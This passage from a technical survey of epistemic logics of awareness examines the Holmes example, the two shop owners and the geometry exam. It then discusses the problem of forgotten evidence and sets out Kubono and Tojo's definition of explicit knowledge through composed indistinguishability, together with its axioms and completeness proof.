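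Galanis therefore drops the condition and lets Holmes consider both states possible at "no intruder" in Watson's space. "Holmes knows that there was no intruder" is then true in Holmes's vocabulary and false in Watson's, so each vocabulary needs its own knowledge operator. A property called Awareness Leads to Knowledge relates these operators. An agent who counts as knowing something when described in a poorer vocabulary also counts as knowing it in a richer one, but the converse can fail. Despite its name, the property does not describe an agent becoming aware of something. In the revised text, Galanis (2011) points out that the model is static and does not specify what would happen if an agent's awareness grew. So the model represents Watson's misjudgement of Holmes, but not the moment when Watson hears about the dog and realises that there was no intruder.

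In the 2007 draft, Watson formally makes no mistake, because someone with only his vocabulary would not know. The revision adds that he does make one outside the bounds of his awareness. He must falsely believe that he is aware of everything, that Holmes is unaware of whatever Watson is unaware of, or that anything else Holmes has in mind is no help. Anyone who has worked with Holmes for long should doubt all three. Galanis's companion paper, *Syntactic foundations for unawareness of theorems* (2011), presents a logic for agents whose only error in reasoning, apart from their unawareness, is to underestimate what more aware agents know.

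In another example from the draft, a man is in a windowless basement while it rains outside. One observer reasons that he can't know it is raining. Another is aware of a computer in the basement that shows pictures from an outdoor camera, and knows that he does know. Suppose the first observer also knows that the man does a certain thing only when he knows it is raining, and then sees him do it. If she trusts her own reasoning, she can only conclude that she is unaware of something, though she can't say what. Galanis also shows that such differences in awareness can lead people who started with the same probabilities to trade on a difference of opinion. In the standard economic model, different information alone can't lead them to do so.

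### Two shop owners

*Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning* (Kubono, Racharak and Tojo 2023) also deals mainly with an error about somebody else's knowledge. Two people, a and b, each own a convenience store and may each open another. Poor harvests have raised the cost of stock, so a reckless expansion would lose a lot of money. Owner a is aware of a new supply route that halves the price of stock (n). Owner b is not, and a doesn't realise this. Both owners are aware of p<sub>a</sub> ("a expands") and p<sub>b</sub> ("b expands").

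In the model, at worlds where the route exists, each owner knows what the other will do. Presumably this is because cheap stock makes expansion profitable, so an owner who knows about the stock can predict the other's choice. Where the route does not exist, each owner knows only his or her own decision. At the world where n, p<sub>a</sub> and p<sub>b</sub> are all true, the only world accessible to either owner is that world itself. The conjunctive definition then gives the following results.

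1. Owner a implicitly knows p<sub>b</sub> and is aware of it, so a explicitly knows p<sub>b</sub>.
2. Since b has no other accessible world, b implicitly knows that a explicitly knows p<sub>b</sub>.
3. The only atomic proposition in "a explicitly knows p<sub>b</sub>" is p<sub>b</sub>, which b is aware of, so b explicitly knows that a explicitly knows p<sub>b</sub>.

By similar reasoning, b explicitly knows p<sub>a</sub>. Kubono and colleagues reject both results because b has never thought of the supply route, and so has no idea how a could know about b's plans and no idea what a will do. They argue that unawareness should affect which worlds an agent can tell apart as well as which sentences she can entertain.

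This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because in the model b implicitly knows that the route exists. That makes sense if b read about the route last year and isn't thinking about it now, but not if b has never come across it. To represent an owner who hasn't, we should make a second world accessible to b that differs from the first only in that the route does not exist. At that world a can't tell what b will do, so b no longer even implicitly knows that a can tell. From there b can also reach worlds where a doesn't expand, so b no longer knows p<sub>a</sub>. The conjunctive definition then gives the right answers, so the mistake was in the choice of accessible worlds.

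Kubono and colleagues also want b to know that a does not know p<sub>b</sub>, just as Watson is sure that Holmes doesn't know. But a does know it, and nobody can know something false. They solve this in much the same way as Galanis, by letting the inner knowledge operator depend on a point of view. Alongside each agent's own awareness set, the model has a set of the propositions a is aware of from b's viewpoint, which can contain only propositions that b is aware of. From b's viewpoint, a is unaware of the route and so doesn't know p<sub>b</sub>, and b can know this without contradiction.

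### The geometry exam

Kubono and Tojo's example from 2025 needs neither a detective's hunch nor a theory of other minds. In a geometry exam, students answer the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Solving the problem takes three mathematical facts:

- f<sub>1</sub>: in a triangle with angles of 30°, 60° and 90°, the sides opposite them are in the ratio 1 : √3 : 2.
- f<sub>2</sub>: an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it.
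- f<sub>3</sub>: angles opposite equal sides are equal.

One figure that fits is a triangle ABD with a right angle at B, an angle of 60° at D, and a side BD of length 1. The line from B through D continues to a point C, so that DC has length 2, and another line joins A to C. Angle x is the angle DCA. By f<sub>1</sub>, DA has length 2 (p<sub>1</sub>), so DA and DC are equal (p<sub>2</sub>). The angle of 60° at D is an exterior angle of triangle ADC, so by f<sub>2</sub> the angles DAC and DCA add up to 60° (p<sub>3</sub>). By f<sub>3</sub> those two angles are equal, so angle x is 30° (p<sub>4</sub>).

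Student a is aware of all three facts and answers yes. Student b is aware of f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>3</sub> but unaware of f<sub>2</sub>. She gets as far as p<sub>2</sub> and stops, because she has nothing that leads to p<sub>3</sub>, and she isn't aware of p<sub>3</sub> either. The wording of the question is important. "What is angle x?" would suggest no particular value, but "Is angle x 30 degrees?" makes b aware of p<sub>4</sub> without helping her to prove it. Kubono and Tojo consider both students after they have finished reasoning, so b's trouble is not that she needs another minute. The conjunctive definition nevertheless leads to the conclusion that she explicitly knows the answer:

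1. Student b implicitly knows f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>, f<sub>3</sub> and the measurements given in the figure.
2. She also implicitly knows the conditional behind each step of the proof, such as (p<sub>2</sub> ∧ p<sub>3</sub> ∧ f<sub>3</sub>) → p<sub>4</sub>.
3. Implicit knowledge is closed under known implication.
4. So she implicitly knows p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>4</sub>.
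5. She is aware of p<sub>4</sub>, because the question asks about it.
6. Anyone who implicitly knows a proposition and is aware of it explicitly knows it.
7. So student b explicitly knows that angle x is 30 degrees.

The last step, from p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and f<sub>3</sub> to p<sub>4</sub>, applies the principle that awareness of the conclusion is enough. Kubono and Tojo accept everything up to (5) but reject (6), because b's information supports p<sub>4</sub> only through p<sub>3</sub>, which is not available to her. They keep the converse of (6), so explicit knowledge still requires both implicit knowledge and awareness. They compare b to a computer system with a large knowledge base and a small current focus. The system implicitly knows everything that follows from the base. They think its explicit knowledge should be what it can infer from the propositions in focus, not everything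 in focus that follows from the base.

Elliott and Giordani, who define implicit belief in terms of explicit belief, would reject (1). f<sub>2</sub> is not among b's explicit beliefs, since she is unaware of it, and it doesn't follow from them, since the geometrical facts are independent of one another in this logic. Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada would replace (6), because for them explicit knowledge requires b to have accepted p<sub>4</sub>, and she has not.

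### Defending the definition against the exam

Someone who wants to keep the conjunctive definition can deny (5) by understanding awareness of p<sub>4</sub> as the ability to work out whether p<sub>4</sub> is true, one of the readings that Fagin and Halpern allowed. Student b can't work it out, so on this reading she is not aware of p<sub>4</sub> and doesn't explicitly know it. Kubono and Tojo exclude this reading at the start by limiting themselves to awareness *of* a proposition, but that choice of subject is not an argument against the defender. However, Belardinelli and Schipper's equivalence result requires awareness to be built from atoms, and awareness as the ability to work something out is not. A defender who handles the exam in this way therefore can't also rely on that result to support the definition.

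The other defence is to accept (7) and treat E as a technical notion. "Student b explicitly knows p<sub>4</sub>" would then mean that her information settles a question that she is able to raise. This is coherent and suits models of ideal reasoners, but people who use the logic usually want E to help explain what agents do. In Schipper's example of the firm, what the buyer explicitly knows matters because it affects what she will pay. On the technical reading, we cannot tell from Ep<sub>4</sub> whether b will answer the question, except by luck (she has an even chance if she guesses). This reading also hides the effect of a hint. If b is stuck and the teacher says "think about exterior angles", she can now answer, yet by the definition she explicitly knew p<sub>4</sub> both before and after the hint.

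A harder question for Kubono and Tojo is whether there is a single sense of "aware" in which b is unaware of f<sub>2</sub> but still implicitly knows it. Suppose that being aware of a proposition means having the concepts to entertain it. Student b knows what angles and sums are, so she is aware of p<sub>3</sub>, and the example no longer works. We could replace her with a student who has no concept of an exterior angle, but then it is doubtful that f<sub>2</sub> is part of that student's information. Suppose instead that being aware of a proposition means that it comes to mind. Then b may well have learned f<sub>2</sub> but failed to think of it, in which case she is unaware of it and still implicitly knows it. The cook's case also needed this second reading.

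But on that reading, b is a little like the chess player whom Kubono and Tojo exclude, since she too has to search for the right fact among all those she learned at school. Still, the chess player can look at every piece on the board and miss the mate, while b would finish the proof as soon as f<sub>2</sub> came to mind. That seems enough to distinguish the cases, though they would be more alike if b had learned more facts.

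### Bergmann on awareness

Kubono and Tojo support their verdict on b with the view that if someone explicitly claims to know a proposition she has inferred, she must have inferred it only from propositions she is aware of. They cite Michael Bergmann's *Justification without Awareness* (2006) for this view, but the book defends epistemic externalism and argues against awareness requirements. Kubono and Tojo write only that one "may take the view", so they need not be claiming that Bergmann holds it.

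Bergmann's target is internalism, to which Fernández-Fernández appealed in defending the conjunctive definition. *A Dilemma for Internalism* (Bergmann 2006) defines internalism more weakly than Fernández-Fernández does, requiring only that the believer be aware, or potentially aware, of something that contributes to the belief's justification. If this awareness has to include conceiving of that thing as contributing to the justification, a regress follows. As Fumerton's review of *Justification Without Awareness* explains, the believer needs a justified belief that the conditions for justification hold, then another about the justification of that belief, and so on through infinitely many beliefs of growing complexity. If the awareness doesn't have to include this, the believer can be aware of what supports her belief without seeing that it is relevant. From her own point of view, her belief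 is then no better than the reliable but unexplained beliefs that internalists criticize externalists for calling justified.

This form of internalism is compatible with the conjunctive definition's verdict on b. She is aware of f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, each of which contributes to the justification of p<sub>4</sub>, and she is potentially aware of f<sub>2</sub>. She therefore meets the condition, but it is only a necessary one, so this doesn't show that she would be justified. Kubono and Tojo need a stricter requirement, that the agent actually has every premise in mind.

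Even the stricter requirement would not be enough for knowledge. If a classmate has f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>, f<sub>3</sub> and the measurements all in mind but doesn't see how they fit together, she can't answer the question any better than b can. This missing-inference case illustrates the second half of Bergmann's dilemma, since she is aware of what supports the answer but not that it supports the answer.

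On Bergmann's own account, roughly, a justified belief must come from faculties that work properly, aim at truth and are reliable in the environment they were designed for, and the believer must not take the belief to be defeated. A student well trained in judging angles by eye might then be justified in believing at a glance that x is 30 degrees, without thinking of exterior angles. Student b lacks this skill and has no belief about x, so this account doesn't support the claim that she knows the answer either.

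### Theorems whose proofs we have forgotten

Whatever one thinks of Bergmann's dilemma, the stricter requirement faces the problem that people forget how they came to know things. Nora used Pythagoras's theorem to find the diagonal of her floor, and like most people who use the theorem, she may once have followed a proof that she couldn't reproduce now. If she can know only what she derives from propositions she has in mind, she doesn't know the theorem. The same goes for student a, who can use f<sub>2</sub>, the exterior-angle fact, without having in mind the earlier propositions from which Euclid proves it. Kubono and Tojo avoid the difficulty because their logic has no geometry built in, so f<sub>2</sub> is simply something that a knows.

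The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls this the problem of forgotten evidence and cites Gilbert Harman and Alvin Goldman among its sources. Harman thought that people generally can't keep track of their original reasons and shouldn't try, because doing so would clutter their minds. Goldman used forgotten evidence as an objection to internalism. Reliabilists hold that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produces or preserves it, and they can say that memory is a reliable process. Internalists usually answer that seeming to remember something is itself a reason to believe it. One objection is that a person who adopted a belief for no good reason, and has forgotten this, may also seem to remember that it is true.

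Forgotten evidence also causes trouble in a slightly different version of the exam example. Suppose student c solved the same problem last week. She has forgotten about exterior angles and, like b, is unaware of f<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub>, but she remembers that the answer was 30 degrees, so she knows the answer. Yet b and c, like the two agents who reached q by different routes, can have the same accessible worlds and the same awareness set. If a definition uses only these two things and denies that b knows the answer, it must also deny that c does.

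The internalist's answer suggests that we could separate them by adding an atomic proposition, "I remember that the answer was 30 degrees". This proposition is true of c and in her awareness set, and b's information rules it out for b. Student c would then have a premise in view. But we would have to add the source of each piece of knowledge to the language by hand whenever the source matters.

Memory also bears on (1). While f<sub>2</sub> is out of b's mind, it is at best a stored belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some internalists say that a stored belief is justified when the person is disposed to recall it. Student b has just failed to recall f<sub>2</sub> when a problem called for it. She may still recall it when someone says "exterior angle", so whether she has the disposition depends on how much prompting we allow. If we allow none, she doesn't know f<sub>2</sub>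 even implicitly, and the argument about the exam fails at its first step. A reliabilist has less reason to doubt that she knows it, if her memory has kept the fact reliably.

### Deduction from premises one does not know

These cases suggest limiting the requirement to conclusions that a person holds because of a deduction she is relying on now. Student c and Nora are then exempt, because c relies on her memory of the answer and Nora on her memory of the theorem. Epistemologists disagree about what a deduction of this kind requires. Luzzi (2014), in *What Does Knowledge-Yielding Deduction Require of Its Premises?*, examines the principle of Knowledge Counter-Closure, which says that if someone believes q solely on the basis of deducing it from p, and she knows q, then she knows p. Ordinary closure runs in the other direction, from knowledge of the premises to knowledge of the conclusion.

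Counter-closure is plausible, and many philosophers accept it, but Ted Warfield described a case that seems to refute it. A speaker with 100 handouts counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that there are enough to go round. There are actually 52 people. The premise is false, so the speaker doesn't know it, but it is natural to say that he knows there are enough handouts. Other philosophers have offered cases in which the premise is true but not known. In *Counter-Closure* (2010), Luzzi argued that, given one such case, either the principle is false, the case is a new kind of Gettier case (a justified true belief that isn't knowledge), or a popular understanding of some supposed Gettier cases is wrong. In the 2014 paper, Luzzi explores giving up the principle, while holding that the counterexamples have limits. Ball and Blome-Tillmann defend the principle.

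This dispute mostly doesn't affect the awareness requirement. Warfield's speaker doesn't know that there are 53 people, but he has the number in mind and reasons from it. So one can give up counter-closure and still hold that a person must be aware of the premises she reasons from.

Keeping counter-closure wouldn't settle the exam case either. The principle applies to someone who believes a conclusion because she has deduced it, but b hasn't deduced that x is 30 degrees and doesn't yet believe it. A defender of the conjunctive definition could add that b does know the premise she would need, p<sub>3</sub>, though only implicitly. To use counter-closure against the definition, we would have to restate the principle for explicit knowledge, so that anyone who explicitly knows q solely by deducing it from p must explicitly know p. Warfield's speaker is a counterexample to that version too, since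 he knows his premise neither explicitly nor implicitly. If we weaken it to require only awareness of p, he is no longer a counterexample, and the principle becomes the requirement that Kubono and Tojo started from.

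## Explicit knowledge defined through composed indistinguishability

A possible-worlds model contains worlds but no premises or inferences, so we can't directly require an agent to be aware of every premise she reasons from. Kubono and Tojo approach the requirement indirectly, by enlarging the set of worlds that an agent has to rule out before she counts as explicitly knowing something. Besides the worlds that her information leaves open, the set now includes worlds that look the same to her only because she isn't thinking about what distinguishes them. They call their system Awareness-Based Indistinguishability Logic, and their paper is due to appear in the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

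### A second relation between worlds

Kubono and Tojo start from Fagin and Halpern's models, with the conditions most applications use: each agent's accessibility relation (~) is an equivalence relation, awareness is built from atoms, and an agent has the same awareness set at any two worlds that ~ links.

The new ingredient is awareness-indistinguishability, written ≈. It links two worlds when both of these conditions hold:

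- The agent has the same awareness set at both worlds.
- Every atomic proposition in that set has the same truth value at both worlds.

The awareness sets and truth values determine which worlds ≈ links, so a modeller doesn't choose ≈ separately. For the cook who isn't thinking about her phone, ≈ links the actual world to one where the phone is red and everything she has in mind is the same. It doesn't link a world with cream in the fridge to one without, because she has the cream in mind. She doesn't know whether there is any cream, and ~ represents that uncertainty.

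Like ~, ≈ is an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into cells. Kubono and Tojo call each cell a *simplified world*, since the agent can't tell its members apart in the terms she is using.

Logicians had used this relation before. Davide Grossi, Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber used it in a logic of games to express *ceteris paribus* claims, which hold "all other things being equal". In their logic, [X]φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world that agrees with it on the atomic propositions in X. If X is an agent's awareness set and is the same at every world, [X] is the operator that Kubono and Tojo write as [≈]. In 2024 Kosuke Udatsu and Katsuhiko Sano introduced such an operator for awareness sets of this kind and treated the cells as an abstraction of the original model.

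Kubono and Tojo use the relation to define explicit knowledge. Take one step to consist of a move along ≈ followed by a move along ~. The composed relation links w to every world that we can reach from w by one or more such steps. Since every world has a loop under both relations, either half of a step can stay where it is, so any chain of ≈ moves and ~ moves will do. The definition is then:

Eφ is true at w exactly when Aφ is true at w and φ is true at every world that the composed relation links to w.

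We can write Cφ for the part about worlds, using the letter from the 2023 paper by Kubono and colleagues. Eφ is then equivalent to Aφ ∧ Cφ, with C replacing the I of the conjunctive definition.

### The exam as a model

Kubono and Tojo model only the last inference of the geometry proof, which leads from p<sub>2</sub> (two sides are equal), p<sub>3</sub> (two angles add up to 60 degrees) and f<sub>3</sub> (angles opposite equal sides are equal) to p<sub>4</sub> (angle x is 30 degrees). The model has three worlds, and w is the actual one.

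| World | p<sub>2</sub> | p<sub>3</sub> | f<sub>3</sub> | p<sub>4</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | true | true | true | true |
| v | true | false | true | true |
| u | true | false | true | false |

For both students, ~ divides the worlds into the cells {w} and {v, u}. At v the sum of the two angles isn't 60 degrees, so the last step of the proof is not available. Since neither student has another way of finding out about x, neither can tell v from u. Student a is aware of all four propositions, and student b of all except p<sub>3</sub>. (The paper says at one point that b is unaware of p<sub>2</sub>, but this is a slip, as the awareness sets it lists show.)

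No triangle could be like v. If the two sides are equal and f<sub>3</sub> holds, then the two angles are equal, so if one of them is 30 degrees, they add up to 60. The model can contain v only because the logic includes no geometry, so the four propositions are independent in it.

For student b at w, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. The only world accessible from w is w itself, and p<sub>4</sub> is true there. So b implicitly knows p<sub>4</sub>.
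2. The exam question mentions p<sub>4</sub>, so she is aware of it.
3. The worlds w and v differ only over p<sub>3</sub>, and b is unaware of p<sub>3</sub>. So w ≈ v for her.
4. Her information does not distinguish v from u, so v ~ u.
5. The composed relation therefore links w to u, where p<sub>4</sub> is false. So b does not explicitly know p<sub>4</sub>.

Student a is aware of p<sub>3</sub>, so for her, ≈ links each world only to itself. The composed relation then links w only to itself, so she explicitly knows p<sub>4</sub>, as she should.

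These are the results for b at w:

| Sentence | Implicitly known | Aware of it | True wherever the composed relation leads | Explicitly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p<sub>2</sub> | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| f<sub>3</sub> | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| p<sub>3</sub> | yes | no | no | no |
| p<sub>4</sub> | yes | yes | no | no |
| (p<sub>2</sub> ∧ p<sub>3</sub> ∧ f<sub>3</sub>) → p<sub>4</sub> | yes | no | yes | no |

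The conjunctive definition gives the same answers except for p<sub>4</sub>, which it counts as explicitly known.

From b's point of view there are only two worlds. One is the cell {w, v}, where x is 30 degrees, and the other is {u}, where it isn't. Her information links them because v ~ u. So the result depends on what b's information would be at v, where the premise she is no longer aware of is false. Neither the conjunctive definition nor speculative knowledge depends on this.

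Under this definition, a hint can also produce explicit knowledge. Suppose that the teacher's remark about exterior angles makes b aware of p<sub>3</sub>. Her accessible worlds stay the same, but ≈ no longer links w to v. The composed relation then links w only to itself, so she explicitly knows p<sub>4</sub>. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada's law Iφ → [+φ]Eφ fails here, because b was already considering p<sub>4</sub> before the hint without explicitly knowing it.

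Kubono and Tojo use changes in awareness to explain how I and C differ. If Cφ is true, becoming aware of φ is enough to make it explicit knowledge, but if only Iφ is true, the agent may have to become aware of everything. They state both results generally, but the results require that φ is a plain fact, that the agent's awareness set is the same at every world, and that no two worlds agree on every atomic proposition. The last condition matters even for an agent who is aware of everything. Suppose she implicitly knows p at one world, and a second world has all the same atomic facts, but her information there leaves open that p is false. Then ≈ links the two worlds, so she doesn't explicitly know p at either.

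### Why one step is not enough

The chains in the definition can have any length, but b's case needed only one step, from w to v by ≈ and then to u by ~. Defining explicit knowledge by single steps would be simpler, but the resulting relation is not an equivalence relation. In the exam model, it is not symmetric, because a single step leads from w to u but none leads back. From u, ≈ leads only to u, and ~ leads from there only to u and v. The relation is not transitive either, because single steps lead from u to v and from v to w, but not from u to w.

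This would affect what an agent knows about her own knowledge. Suppose b is also wondering whether there is another question overleaf (g). Let g be true at w, v and u, and add a world s that is like w except that g is false. Suppose she can't tell s from w and her other links stay the same. She is aware of g, so no other world looks like s to her. A single step from s therefore leads only to s and w. Since p<sub>4</sub> is true at both, she would explicitly know p<sub>4</sub> at s. But a single step from w leads to u, so she wouldn't know it at w. At s she would then know the answer without knowing that she knew it, only because she hadn't turned the page. If we allow longer chains, she doesn't explicitly know p<sub>4</sub> at either world.

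With chains of any length, we get an equivalence relation.

- It is reflexive, because a step can stay put in both halves.
- It is transitive, because we can join two chains to make a longer one.
- It is symmetric, because we can retrace every step. If w ≈ t and t ~ u, then u ≈ u and u ~ t make one step, from u to t, and t ≈ w and w ~ w make another, from t to w. We can undo a longer chain one step at a time.

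Kubono and Tojo call this relation the transitive closure of the composition of ≈ and ~. It gives the finest partition of the worlds in which any two worlds linked by ≈ or by ~ share a cell.

The same construction appears in the theory of *common knowledge*. A group has common knowledge of φ when everyone in it knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. We evaluate this in a model by following chains that combine the accessibility relations of all the members. So Cφ amounts to common knowledge between two imaginary people, Ida, who has exactly b's information, and Ava, who can see the truth value of everything b is aware of and nothing else. At w, both know that x is 30 degrees. But Ava can't tell w from v, and at v Ida wouldn't know that x is 30 degrees. So at w Ava doesn't know that Ida knows it, and it is not common knowledge between them.

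### What explicit knowledge is like under this definition

Explicit knowledge implies implicit knowledge, because the composed relation links w to every world accessible from it, and it implies awareness by definition. But implicit knowledge and awareness together do not imply explicit knowledge, as b's case shows, so the definition no longer validates the principle that awareness of the conclusion is enough for explicit knowledge of it. If φ is p<sub>2</sub> ∧ p<sub>3</sub> ∧ f<sub>3</sub> and ψ is p<sub>4</sub>, then b implicitly knows φ and φ → ψ and is aware of ψ, but does not explicitly know ψ.

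Whatever an agent explicitly knows is true, and she explicitly knows that she knows it. Both follow because the composed relation is an equivalence relation and an agent's awareness set never changes along a chain. Negative introspection fails, as it does under the conjunctive definition, but it holds in a weak form:

¬Eφ ∧ Aφ → E¬Eφ

If b is aware of φ and does not explicitly know it, then φ is false at some world in her cell. So ¬Eφ is true at every world in the cell, and she is aware of ¬Eφ because it has the same atoms as φ. She therefore explicitly knows that she doesn't explicitly know φ.

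Similarly, an agent who is aware of φ explicitly knows that she is aware of it. If she is unaware of φ, she knows only implicitly that she is unaware of it.

Explicit knowledge of one's *implicit* knowledge is less regular. At w, b implicitly knows p<sub>4</sub> and is aware of it, but she does not explicitly know that she implicitly knows it, because at v she doesn't. Kubono and Tojo also list the following principle for implicit ignorance as valid:

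¬Iφ ∧ Aφ → E¬Iφ

Their own model is a counterexample. At v, b is aware of p<sub>4</sub> but does not implicitly know it. The composed relation links v to w, where she implicitly knows p<sub>4</sub>. So at v she does not explicitly know that she lacks this implicit knowledge.

The agent is still omniscient within her own vocabulary, in the sense that she explicitly knows every consequence of her explicit knowledge that she is aware of. The definition restricts which information an agent can use, but she still draws every conclusion she can from that information, so it doesn't help with Nora's unfinished sum.

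### Comparison with Fagin and Halpern's logic

Kubono and Tojo prove that their language is more expressive than one with only A, I and the conjunctive E. For one half of the proof, they replace each Eφ in a sentence of Fagin and Halpern's logic with Iφ ∧ Aφ, which preserves the sentence's meaning.

For the other half, we need two situations that only the richer language can distinguish. Compare w in the exam model with w in a second model that contains no other world. Any sentence built with A, I and the conjunctive E has the same truth value at w in both models, because ~ leads from w only to w for both students. But by the composed definition, b explicitly knows p<sub>4</sub> in the one-world model and not in the exam model, which has three worlds. So no sentence of Fagin and Halpern's language is equivalent to this Ep<sub>4</sub>. Kubono and Tojo also compare a three-world model with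 a one-world model, though their proof assigns the two results to the wrong models, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

The example also shows a drawback of the extra expressive power. In standard epistemic logic, and in Fagin and Halpern's, deleting the worlds that no chain of ~ links connects to w doesn't change what is true at w. Under the composed definition, whether b knows the answer at w can depend on worlds that neither student's information leaves open there, so anyone building a model has to decide which of those worlds to include.

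Kubono and Tojo also show that Fagin and Halpern's logic can be embedded in theirs. They state that a sentence is valid in one logic exactly when it is valid in the other, but this is true only if we first translate the sentence by replacing Eφ with Iφ ∧ Aφ. For example, Iφ ∧ Aφ → Eφ is valid in Fagin and Halpern's logic and invalid in Kubono and Tojo's, but its translation, Iφ ∧ Aφ → Iφ ∧ Aφ, is trivially valid in both. Kubono and Tojo's logic therefore contains the old logic, with its E read as an abbreviation, alongside a new E that obeys different laws.

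### Axioms, and why one of them is an induction principle

The axioms for I and [≈] are the usual ones for equivalence relations. Others reduce awareness of a sentence to awareness of its atoms, or state that an agent implicitly knows what she is and isn't aware of. The axiom Ap ∧ p → [≈]p says that a true atomic proposition she is aware of stays true at every world that looks the same to her. Three more concern C and E:

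- **Mix:** Cφ → φ ∧ [≈]ICφ
- **Induction:** C(φ → [≈]Iφ) → (φ → Cφ)
- **Definition of E:** Eφ ↔ Aφ ∧ Cφ

Kubono and Tojo take the mix and induction axioms from the logic of common knowledge. Under the mix axiom, if Cφ is true, then φ is true here and Cφ is still true after one more step. Applying the axiom repeatedly shows that φ is true after any finite number of steps.

The mix axiom allows C to reach worlds that are not at the end of such chains. Suppose that we misread Cφ as "φ is true at every world in the model". The mix axiom is still true, and so are the general laws that C shares with I, such as closure under known implication. But Cp<sub>4</sub> would be false, because p<sub>4</sub> is false at u, so student a would not explicitly know p<sub>4</sub>. The induction axiom rules out this misreading. By this axiom, if φ is true at a world, and no step within that world's cell leads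 from a world where φ is true to one where it is false, then φ is true throughout the cell. For student a at w, the cell is {w}, and p<sub>4</sub> is true there and stays true after every step, so the axiom gives Cp<sub>4</sub>.

Induction also lets us prove things about C in a finite number of lines. Here is a proof that an agent who is aware of φ explicitly knows that she is.

1. Awareness doesn't change along ≈ or ~, so Aφ → [≈]IAφ is a theorem.
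2. Since it is a theorem, it is true at every world in the cell, which gives C(Aφ → [≈]IAφ).
3. By the induction axiom, Aφ → CAφ.
4. Being aware of φ is the same as being aware of Aφ, so Aφ → EAφ.

Line 1 uses the fact that awareness stays constant along ≈ as well as ~. The printed list of axioms includes this only for I, although Kubono and Tojo refer in their commentary to axioms that cover [≈] too. We therefore have to add Aφ → [≈]Aφ, which the other axioms don't imply.

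The logic is not *compact*. In a compact logic, if every finite subset of a set of sentences can be true together, so can the whole set. Consider the set containing ¬Cφ and the sentences saying that φ is true at every world one step away, at every world two steps away, and so on. Every finite subset can be true together, because the first world where φ is false might be further away than any of its sentences reach. But the whole set can't be true together, since φ would have to be false at some world in the cell and true at every distance.

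The chain length required depends on the agent's vocabulary. If she is aware of n atomic propositions, there are 2<sup>n</sup> ways to assign them truth values, so there are at most 2<sup>n</sup> simplified worlds with that awareness set. A chain that returns to a simplified world can be shortened along ≈, so chains of at most 2<sup>n</sup> steps are enough. Compactness therefore fails in this way only because the language has infinitely many atomic propositions, which leaves n unbounded.

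Because compactness fails, no system of finite proofs can derive Cφ from the infinite list of sentences about single steps. Kubono and Tojo still prove that every valid sentence is a theorem, using a method developed for common knowledge. For each sentence, they build a model from a finite set of related sentences, so they don't need the infinite list.

Their completeness proof has a gap, which we can fill. The model they build gives the operator [≈] its own relation. They show that this relation links only worlds that agree on everything the agent is aware of, but the definition of ≈ requires it to link *all* such worlds. If the language has infinitely many atomic propositions, we can choose some that don't occur in the stock, make the agent aware of them, and assign their truth values so that any two worlds the relation doesn't link differ on at least one of them. The completeness theorem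 then holds, with the extra axiom for awareness.

### Earlier versions with viewpoints

Kubono and colleagues' 2023 logic already defined explicit knowledge by awareness and chains of two relations, but it was mainly meant to describe what people think about each other's knowledge. Its awareness sets depend on viewpoints, as in the example of the shop owners, and are the same at every world. Each pair of agents i and j has its own version of ≈, which relates worlds that agree on every atom in j's awareness set from i's viewpoint. Agent j explicitly knows φ from i's viewpoint when φ contains only atoms in that set and is true at the end of every chain that combines this version of ≈ with j's accessibility relation.

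The model of the two shop owners has eight worlds, one for each combination of truth values for n (there is a cheap supply route), p<sub>a</sub> and p<sub>b</sub>. From b's viewpoint, neither owner is aware of n. So for a as b sees her, ≈ links the actual world, where all three propositions are true, to the world that differs only in having no supply route. In that world a's information doesn't settle what b will do, so the composed relation also reaches a world where b doesn't expand and p<sub>b</sub> is false. From b's viewpoint, then, a doesn't know p<sub>b</sub>. The same holds at all eight worlds, which is why b can explicitly know that a doesn't know p<sub>b</sub>.

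The 2023 paper also lets agents become aware of things. It says that once b becomes aware of the route, b will explicitly know that a knows p<sub>b</sub>. By the paper's own definitions, b must also come to think of a as aware of the route, because b's view of a's awareness is a separate set.

Pairs of agents can't represent what a thinks b thinks about a, so *Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge* (Kubono 2024) uses sequences of agents of any length. In this version of the story, a is aware of a cheap wholesaler and wrongly believes that b is too, but also believes that b takes a to be unaware of it. The sequence (a, b, a) stands for a as b sees her, according to a. The awareness set for a longer sequence can't contain anything missing from the set for the sequence it extends, because we can't credit someone with thinking of things we haven't thought of ourselves. The grammar also excludes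 sentences that switch from one agent's viewpoint to another's, such as "a explicitly knows that c, as b sees c, explicitly knows φ".

Kubono argues that the operator for b as a sees him expresses knowledge, not just a's belief, because whatever this imagined b knows is true. But that doesn't guarantee that the real b knows it. For example, if a knows that the wholesaler exists, then a explicitly knows that the imagined b knows a's plans, while the real b has no idea of them.

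The 2025 logic drops viewpoints and lets awareness sets vary from world to world. In the shop model, b still does not explicitly know that a knows p<sub>b</sub>, because b's chain leads to a world without the route, where a does not know p<sub>b</sub>. But b cannot explicitly know that a does *not* know p<sub>b</sub> either, because the logic has no separate operator for a as b sees her.

### A translation into the lattice models

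Kubono and Tojo (2025) point out that their simplified worlds resemble the states in Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's poorer spaces. Their example has two propositions, p and q, and four agents, who are aware of both, of p only, of q only and of neither. Grouping the same four worlds by each agent's ≈ gives four divisions, which match the four spaces of the lattice.

Kubono (2026), in *On Translating Epistemic Operators in a Logic of Awareness*, turns this resemblance into a translation. The translation maps a model in which each agent's awareness set is the same at every world to Belardinelli and Schipper's version of the lattice, in which each agent has an implicit set at every state. For each vocabulary, it merges the worlds that agree on everything the vocabulary can express, and the merged worlds become the states of a space. The main theorem concerns the operator [≈]I[≈], which is true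 of a sentence when the sentence holds after every move along ≈, then ~, then ≈ again. For a plain sentence containing exactly the atomic propositions the agent is aware of, [≈]I[≈] is true of it in the original model if and only if the agent implicitly knows it at the corresponding state of the lattice.

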